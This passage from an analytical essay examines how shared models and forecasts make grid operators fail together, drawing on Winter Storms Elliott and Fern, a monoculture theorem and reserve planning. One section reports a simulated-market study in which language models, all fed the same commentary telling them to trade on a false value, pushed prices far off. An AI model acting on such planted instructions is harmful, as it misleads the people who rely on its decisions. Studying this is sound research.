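- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is worth more on average than its second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if each used its own ranking.

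A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One candidate is worth 10, another 2 and the third 0. A ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. Each firm's own ranking is reversed 30% of the time, and the algorithm's 20% of the time.

| Choice of ranking | Average value for each firm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 5.13 and 5.13 | 10.26 |
| One uses the algorithm | 5.82 with the algorithm, 4.82 without | 10.64 |
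| Both use the algorithm | 5.00 and 5.00 | 10.00 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whether or not its rival has switched. It gets 5.82 instead of 5.13 if the rival has not, and 5.00 instead of 4.82 if the rival has. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with 5.00 instead of the 5.13 it started with. When they share the algorithm, both miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm is wrong, which is 20% of the time. With separate rankings, both miss that candidate only when both rankings are reversed, which is 9% of the time.

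This result occurs only in a narrow range, when the algorithm is wrong between about 17% and 22% of the time. With fewer errors, sharing the algorithm would raise the total, and with more, a firm would keep its own ranking when its rival used the algorithm.

The theorem depends on the two firms competing for the same people. One grid operator's accurate load forecast takes nothing from its neighbour. The operators compete only later, when both try to buy the same spare power, just as retailers compete when they order from the same supplier. For infrastructure, the theorem is therefore mainly a warning that the most accurate choice for each user can be a poor choice for the group, and it does not predict how often grids will run short.

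### A philosophical critique

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the dangers of monoculture are smaller than critics suppose. It mainly disputes the claim that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. Raghavan also co-wrote the theorem.

They count the possible outcomes for three candidates and two jobs. A given candidate gets no job in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the ranking is shared, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs if there are two separate rankings. Both fractions equal one third because two of the three candidates get a job either way.

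This reply doesn't work for power shortages, because the number of failures is not fixed. One operator's correct forecast doesn't cause another to run short. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would leave more people without a job if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score. A grid that sheds load once its shortage passes some level is closer to that case.

Their argument about information applies much better to forecasting. They accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one of the same quality. But a single system combining them all can do at least as well, and often better, though they doubt it is always practical to build.

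Suppose five areas each have a load of 20,000 MW, and five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 3%, or 600 MW in each area. Each model would make the same percentage error in every area.

| Models in use | Typical error in each area | Typical error for the region |
|---|---|---|
| A different model in each area | 600 MW | 1,342 MW |
| One of the five models everywhere | 600 MW | 3,000 MW |
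| The average of all five everywhere | 268 MW | 1,342 MW |

If all five operators use the average, their errors are perfectly correlated, but the region is no worse off than with five separate models, and each operator has a much smaller error to cover. Correlation alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. A bias shared by all five models would remain either way.

### Language models trading on the same news

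Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined a similar question in simulated financial markets. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that reacted to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were correlated between models, more strongly for more capable pairs. Pairs from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies, so changing supplier may not make errors independent.

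Averaging any number of these models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for one model. This is the same limit as in the earlier formula for averaging load forecasts.

When the language models received accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary each round that claimed the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets where only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

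A shared weather forecast could similarly help all grid operators when it is right and mislead them all when it is wrong. But the models received commentary with instructions to trade on a false value, which is harsher than an unintentional forecasting error, and the correlation result comes from only seven models. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern occurs outside finance.

### When sharing lowers the total error

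A shared forecast can reduce a region's total error if it is accurate enough. Suppose *n* equal areas use separate weather forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of *a* and a correlation of ρ. Replacing them with one forecast whose error has a standard deviation of *b* lowers the total weather error if

*b* < *a* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

Four areas with uncorrelated forecast errors gain from sharing a forecast only if it cuts the typical error by more than half. If the correlation is already 0.6, a cut of about 16% is enough. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, WeatherNext2 improved the overall temperature score by 25% compared with the physical ensemble. If the typical error fell by the same amount, four operators would gain from sharing WeatherNext2 whenever the correlation between their existing forecast errors was above about 0.42.

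Sharing therefore does the least harm where separate forecasts would have failed together anyway, which may be the case in a very large storm. The relevant values of *a*, *b* and ρ are those on extreme days.

The formula also leaves out faults like the double-counted holiday. If four operators with separate software each had such a fault on one random day in 1,000, all four would almost never have one on the same day. If they shared the software and the fault was in its code, all four would have it on the same day about once every three years. But the first operator to notice could warn the others, and one fix from the vendor would correct all four forecasts.

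## What can keep forecasters from failing together

Winter Storms Fern and Gianna caused no significant disruption to the electricity or gas systems in early 2026. When FERC announced the findings of its joint review with NERC that September, it credited better preparation, earlier plant starts, cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. It listed better load forecasts among the improvements still needed, almost three years after the Elliott inquiry had recommended them. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, adds that power transfers between regions played a key role in avoiding blackouts.

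The argument for joint failure has five premises, and making any one of them false can keep wrong forecasts from causing load shedding. Operators can therefore get through a storm even with poor forecasts.

### Longer records and simulated extremes

The first premise is that operators fit their models to similar ordinary periods. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations*, its forecasters responded to the storm by arranging, by December 2023, to use its long-range planners' model in parallel with their own. The planners' model draws on a longer history and uses a different method.

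Old load data become less representative as customers change how they heat their homes, so a modeller can take the temperatures from an old freeze and simulate the load that today's customers would draw. If a boosted-tree model trains on such days, its forecast no longer has to stay flat below −5 °C, but the load it forecasts at −15 °C comes from the simulator. Estimates of the Texan peak in February 2021 range from 76,800 to 88,700 MW, so two careful teams could train on simulated loads almost 12,000 MW apart. If neighbouring operators bought the same simulator, their forecasts would share its bias.

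Testing a model on simulated extremes is safer than training it on them, because a bad simulation used only for testing does not alter the daily forecast. After Winter Storm Elliott, one organisation ran a mock winter peak to check that it could meet record demand, according to a 2024 presentation by FERC's Chanel Chasanov and colleagues.

Operators can also lose real extremes from their training data after recording them. In January 2024, one operator's load rose so far above earlier peaks that its system flagged the correct readings as "bad data". A model refitted to the cleaned record would have learned nothing from those hours. A fixed-length training window also removes extremes, but more slowly. PJM's models for Elliott used data from the three years up to mid-2022. If PJM kept that window length, Elliott will have dropped out of the data before the winter of 2026–27.

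### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

When a storm takes every model outside its usual range, an alarm can warn the operator while there is still time to start power plants, though it cannot prevent the problem. The simplest alarm compares each input with its past range, so it misses days when each input is ordinary but their combination is unusual.

Let *a* be tomorrow's forecast temperature and *b* today's temperature, both in standard deviations from the winter average, and let ρ be their correlation. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is (the squared Mahalanobis distance) is

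D² = (*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose ρ is 0.9. In a steady cold spell, with today and tomorrow both 1.5 standard deviations below average, D² is 2.4. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, about three days in ten are at least that unusual. If the temperature instead falls from 1 standard deviation above average today to 1.5 below tomorrow, D² is 31, which would occur about once in six million days under the same assumption. Real temperatures drop suddenly more often than this, but D² is still useful for ranking how unusual the two cases are. An alarm that checked only tomorrow's temperature could not distinguish the two cases, because that temperature is the same in both.

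The alarm does not go off when only the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, as in a lockdown. It also needs a roughly correct weather forecast. The person who takes over can make things worse, as PJM's staff did when they lowered the forecast for Christmas Eve 2022. A default action, such as starting extra plants, would limit the harm from a bad guess during a storm.

PJM has since improved its forecast staffing and set up a process to identify and adjust for the risk of forecast errors in extreme weather. MISO (2025) planned to use an Operational Risk Model to prepare for difficult winter days. Some of the operators interviewed about January 2024 let staff adjust forecasts by hand, but Chasanov and colleagues give no error figures, so it is hard to tell how much these adjustments help.

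### Different models and different weather

PJM's second model is also relevant to the third premise, that errors go in the same direction. As the earlier examples of model diversity showed, a second model helps only if it does well on days that are hard for the first. It gives little protection when both models use the same wrong weather forecast.

How the operator combines the models matters as well. If one model forecasts 127,000 MW and the other 134,000 MW, the average of 130,500 MW hides the most useful information, which is that two reasonable models disagree by 7,000 MW. When the gap is unusually wide, the operator could start enough plants to meet the higher forecast.

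A second model is hard to keep in use. It may be less accurate than the main one on most days of the year, and somebody has to pay for its upkeep and for a second weather supplier.

### Planning for the 95th percentile

The fourth premise is that operators act before anyone corrects the error. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each possible load, so operators can allow for the error before they know its size. The numbers in this example are invented.

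| Load | Chance on a stormy day | Chance on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 MW | 70% | 90% |
| 102,000 MW | – | 10% |
| 104,000 MW | 20% | – |
| 112,000 MW | 10% | – |
| **Average** | **102,000 MW** | **100,200 MW** |
| **95th percentile** | **112,000 MW** | **102,000 MW** |

An operator that has only enough plants ready for the average load runs short by 2,000 MW on 20% of stormy days and by 10,000 MW on another 10%. Preparing for the 95th percentile of load takes another 10,000 MW. The last 8,000 MW of this is needed on only 10% of stormy days, so it is worth having if shedding one megawatt for an hour costs customers more than ten times as much as keeping one megawatt ready for an hour.

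On an ordinary day, the same rule requires only 1,800 MW above the average. With ten stormy days a year, the extra capacity averages about 2,000 MW, a fifth of what an operator would need to prepare for a storm every day.

However, this rule is sensitive to small changes in the forecast. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of 112,000 MW at 4% instead of 10%, and the chance of 100,000 MW at 76%. The 95th percentile then falls to 104,000 MW, leaving the operator 8,000 MW short in the worst case. Weighing the cost of a shortage against its probability is less sensitive to such changes. At a 4% chance, the last 8,000 MW is still worthwhile if shedding load costs more than 25 times as much as keeping that capacity ready.

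Forecasters have the least information about these rare outcomes. In the record-heat tests described earlier, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles. A percentile calculated from errors on ordinary days would be even less reliable.

Planners already use percentiles for whole seasons. NYISO (2026) forecast a New York winter peak of 24,200 MW, with a 90th percentile of 25,239 MW, and reported an actual peak of 24,317 MW on 7 February. The forecast was 0.5% below the actual peak, but one winter cannot validate the 90th percentile, which the winter peak should exceed about once in ten years.

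By December 2023, PJM had adjusted the conditions that trigger extra reserves in daily operations to account for gas pipeline restrictions and other risks. It was still developing a trigger for plant failures at extreme temperatures and considering larger day-ahead reserves on risky days. It had also not yet completed its plan to extend the weather forecast from 7 to 15 days.

The longer horizon matters because grid operators may have to commit gas plants several days ahead. Before Fern, PJM had to choose by 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January which gas plants to commit until 10 a.m. on Tuesday. A better forecast on Monday would have come too late for that decision. Any percentile used in such a decision should therefore come from four-day forecast errors, which are usually larger than day-ahead errors.

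### Reserves for when neighbours are short too

The fifth premise is that each operator's back-up depends on its neighbours, as LG&E/KU's did when PJM and TVA ran short in Elliott.

Suppose a 2,000 MW import is available on 98% of all days, but on only half of the days when the buyer is short of power. A planner who uses the 98% figure will count on almost the whole import. On the days when the buyer is short, the import averages only 1,000 MW, and even that overstates its value, because on half of those days nothing arrives. Planners should therefore measure how often imports arrive during shared emergencies, although there are so few of these that the estimate will be rough.

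An operator can also keep its own back-up. During Fern, PJM placed about 5,000 MW of oil-fired turbines in an emergency-only category to save their fuel, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). These roughly 90 units had enough oil for 32 hours or less. Holding them back protected PJM against a long cold spell but left less capacity for normal use.

Distant regions may be able to help more than nearby ones. In January 2024, power on part of the western grid flowed from south to north, against its usual direction, to reach the areas with the worst cold. RTO Insider's *January 2026 winter storm* reports that the Southwest Power Pool exported up to 3,500 MW during that storm because it had plenty of wind power. Distant regions cannot help if the storm covers them too or if the lines between the regions are full.

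### The storms of January 2024 and January 2025

Winter Storms Gerri and Heather crossed North America in January 2024, and no grid operator shed load. Some operators said their load forecasts had improved, and they credited the use of more inputs, including temperature forecasts and holiday settings. They also had better weather forecasts than in earlier storms.

These claims come from voluntary interviews with about twenty organisations that Chasanov and colleagues agreed not to name. Interviewees in the eastern and Texan grids also said the weather had been less severe than in Uri and Elliott. Some still had problems with forecasting. One operator got its load forecast wrong and then added to the resulting risk by being slow to buy power. At least one operator reached alert level 3.

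The Arctic storms of January 2025 were a harder test of supply. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) reports that unplanned outages peaked at 71,022 MW, again without load shedding. That is 22% below the 90,500 MW in Winter Storm Elliott, even though the 2025 figure covers a larger area. PJM's load reached a winter record of about 145,000 MW, and Utility Dive reports that PJM was exporting 7,650 MW during a peak period.

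For the forecasting models, however, January 2025 was probably easier than Elliott, because the largest 12-hour fall in temperature, averaged across weather stations, was about half as big.

| Region | Elliott | Late January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic | 36.7 °F (20.4 °C) | 18.5 °F (10.3 °C) |
| Southeast | 35.3 °F (19.6 °C) | 18.2 °F (10.1 °C) |

Before Elliott, PJM's models had no examples of a sudden temperature drop. The 2025 storms were cold enough to set load records, but they did not bring the sudden drop that had disrupted the forecasts most during Elliott.

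### Winter Storm Fern

According to the American Public Power Association, NERC warned operators in its advice for the winter of 2025–26 that short-term forecasts may underestimate load in extreme cold. But in *Winter Storm Fern's Impacts on Power Markets*, Miller (2026) found that peak load forecasts during the storm for the three largest US operators, PJM, MISO and ERCOT, were 5% to 12% too high.

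Duke Energy Carolinas and Southern Company tended to forecast too little load. Miller, an analyst at the data company FactSet, writes that Duke's record load of 22,200 MW on 27 January was 30% above its forecast peak for the storm. That implies a forecast of about 17,100 MW and an error of −23%, twice the worst error reported for any operator on 23 December 2022. The 30% figure needs confirmation, because Miller may have compared the record with a forecast for another day.

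The two groups' errors could partly offset each other in Fern, unlike in Elliott, where most of the known errors were under-forecasts. But the two southeastern companies are neighbours, so the third premise may still have held locally. A correct or high load forecast also did not guarantee enough power. MISO's forecast of its peak during the storm was too high, yet it bought up to 3,000 MW of emergency power from PJM on 24 January.

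PJM's case is the best documented. On 22 January, it forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of 27 January. Its highest load during the storm was 140,049 MW, two days later, so the forecast for the 27th was at least 7,298 MW, or 5%, too high.

Most of this was a weather error. The effective temperature, which allows for wind, was 6 °F (3.3 °C) higher than forecast. PJM had expected the day to be 2 °F colder than the record day in January 2025 and had added about 2,000 MW for that, or roughly 1,000 MW per degree. At that rate, the temperature error accounts for about 6,000 MW. The weather forecasts were too cold all week, even one day ahead. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) also gives the weather, including more cloud than expected, as a main reason for lower load in Texas.

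School and government closures account for some of the rest. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., only hours before the morning peak. PJM has no common source for closures and finds it hard to estimate their effect in megawatts. Closures are a small relation shift within a cold-weather event, and PJM says remote work has made them more common.

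Jim Robb (2026), the head of NERC, told Congress that Fern was a "near-miss event". POWER's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at level 3. Robb acknowledged that the storm was milder than first forecast and that closures had reduced demand. He warned that a larger, longer and colder storm might have ended very differently.

### How much the forecasts helped

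PJM's figures allow a rough comparison of what kept its supply adequate in Fern. The last line estimates how many more megawatts PJM would have lost if its outage rate had been 24%, as in Elliott, instead of Fern's preliminary 13.3% (24,273 MW).

| Source of relief | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Load below the forecast of 22 January | at least 7,300 MW |
| Plants running beyond permit limits under an emergency order | up to 5,200 MW |
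| Outage rate lower than in Elliott | 19,700 MW |

Fewer plant failures gave PJM more spare capacity than lower load and the emergency order combined. The figure for the order is a maximum because it is the combined capacity of 39 units that exceeded their limits at different times, for about 27 hours each on average. Without the order, a plant facing an emissions limit might also have cut its output, so the effects overlap.

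Milder weather probably also explains part of the lower outage rate. PJM's coldest effective temperature, weighted by load, was 0 °F (−18 °C) in Fern and −7 °F (−22 °C) in Elliott. Gas production in the north-eastern states fell by about 5% in Fern, compared with 30% in Elliott. PJM attributes the smaller drop to better winter preparation by gas producers, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of preparation from that of weather.

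None of the relief came from a more accurate load forecast. PJM's forecast was too high, which is the safer error, and it may have helped by leading PJM to start more plants early. If the weather forecast had instead been 6 °F too warm, PJM would have expected about 6,000 MW less load than it got. The absence of load shedding in Fern is therefore good evidence that plants and preparation had improved, but it gives almost no reason to think forecasters would avoid another shared under-forecast.

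### The price of caution

In January 2024, PJM spent $53.5 million to start and run plants outside its normal market to keep the grid reliable, according to RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Gerri*. Such costs can recur in every cold spell, even if the extra plants turn out not to be needed. Whether they are worth paying depends on how likely a shortage is and how much it would cost, as in the percentile example.

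Over-forecasting also distorts prices. During Fern, the day-ahead price in Texas rose above $1,800 per MWh, but the real-time price at the hour of the expected peak was $270. In Chicago, the real-time price fell to −$315, so generators had to pay to keep producing. Miller attributes this to strong winds and to plants that stayed on after selling their power a day ahead. Full transmission lines kept the surplus from reaching other parts of PJM.

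If many operators over-forecast together, they may also compete for fuel that they will not all need. Before Fern, PJM judged gas availability to be at very high risk, partly because forecasts showed record demand for electricity and gas at the same time. Gas prices rose well above $100 per million British thermal units at many eastern trading points and approached $300 in New York and New England. The cold itself and pipeline limits may explain most of this increase. But early purchases by one utility could take scarce gas from a neighbouring utility, just as a retailer's inflated order can take scarce goods from another retailer.

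When operators deliberately raise their load forecast, colleagues and traders can no longer tell the expected load from the safety margin. One person may add a second margin, while another may subtract the first because experience has taught them that the forecast runs high. Operators can avoid this by publishing an unbiased forecast and setting the reserve separately.

### Retraining on a passing anomaly

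Fast updating worked well during the long lockdowns, but a storm provides only a few days of data, and the next storm may be different. According to PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026), temperatures were lower than forecast during the first cold spell of the 2025–26 winter, in December. In late January they were higher than forecast. If PJM had responded to the December error by assuming that every cold day would be 3 °F colder than forecast, it would have added about 3,000 MW to its over-forecast of demand in January.

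Closures could create a similar problem, remedying one shared error but causing another. Suppose they lower load by 2,000 MW on several freezing weekdays, and an operator refits its model to those days without recording that schools were shut. The model may then forecast load 2,000 MW too low on the next freezing weekday when schools are open. The models of neighbouring operators that went through the same storm could all learn the same false pattern.

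A temporary correction is safer than refitting the whole model. If the operator subtracts half of a 7,000 MW over-forecast on the first day and halves the correction each day after that, the correction is less than 60 MW on the eighth day. The model stays unchanged until somebody has checked whether the storm data reflect a lasting change. The drawback is that the forecasts adapt slowly to a permanent change, such as customers switching to electric heating, so the operator still has to refit the model on a longer record.
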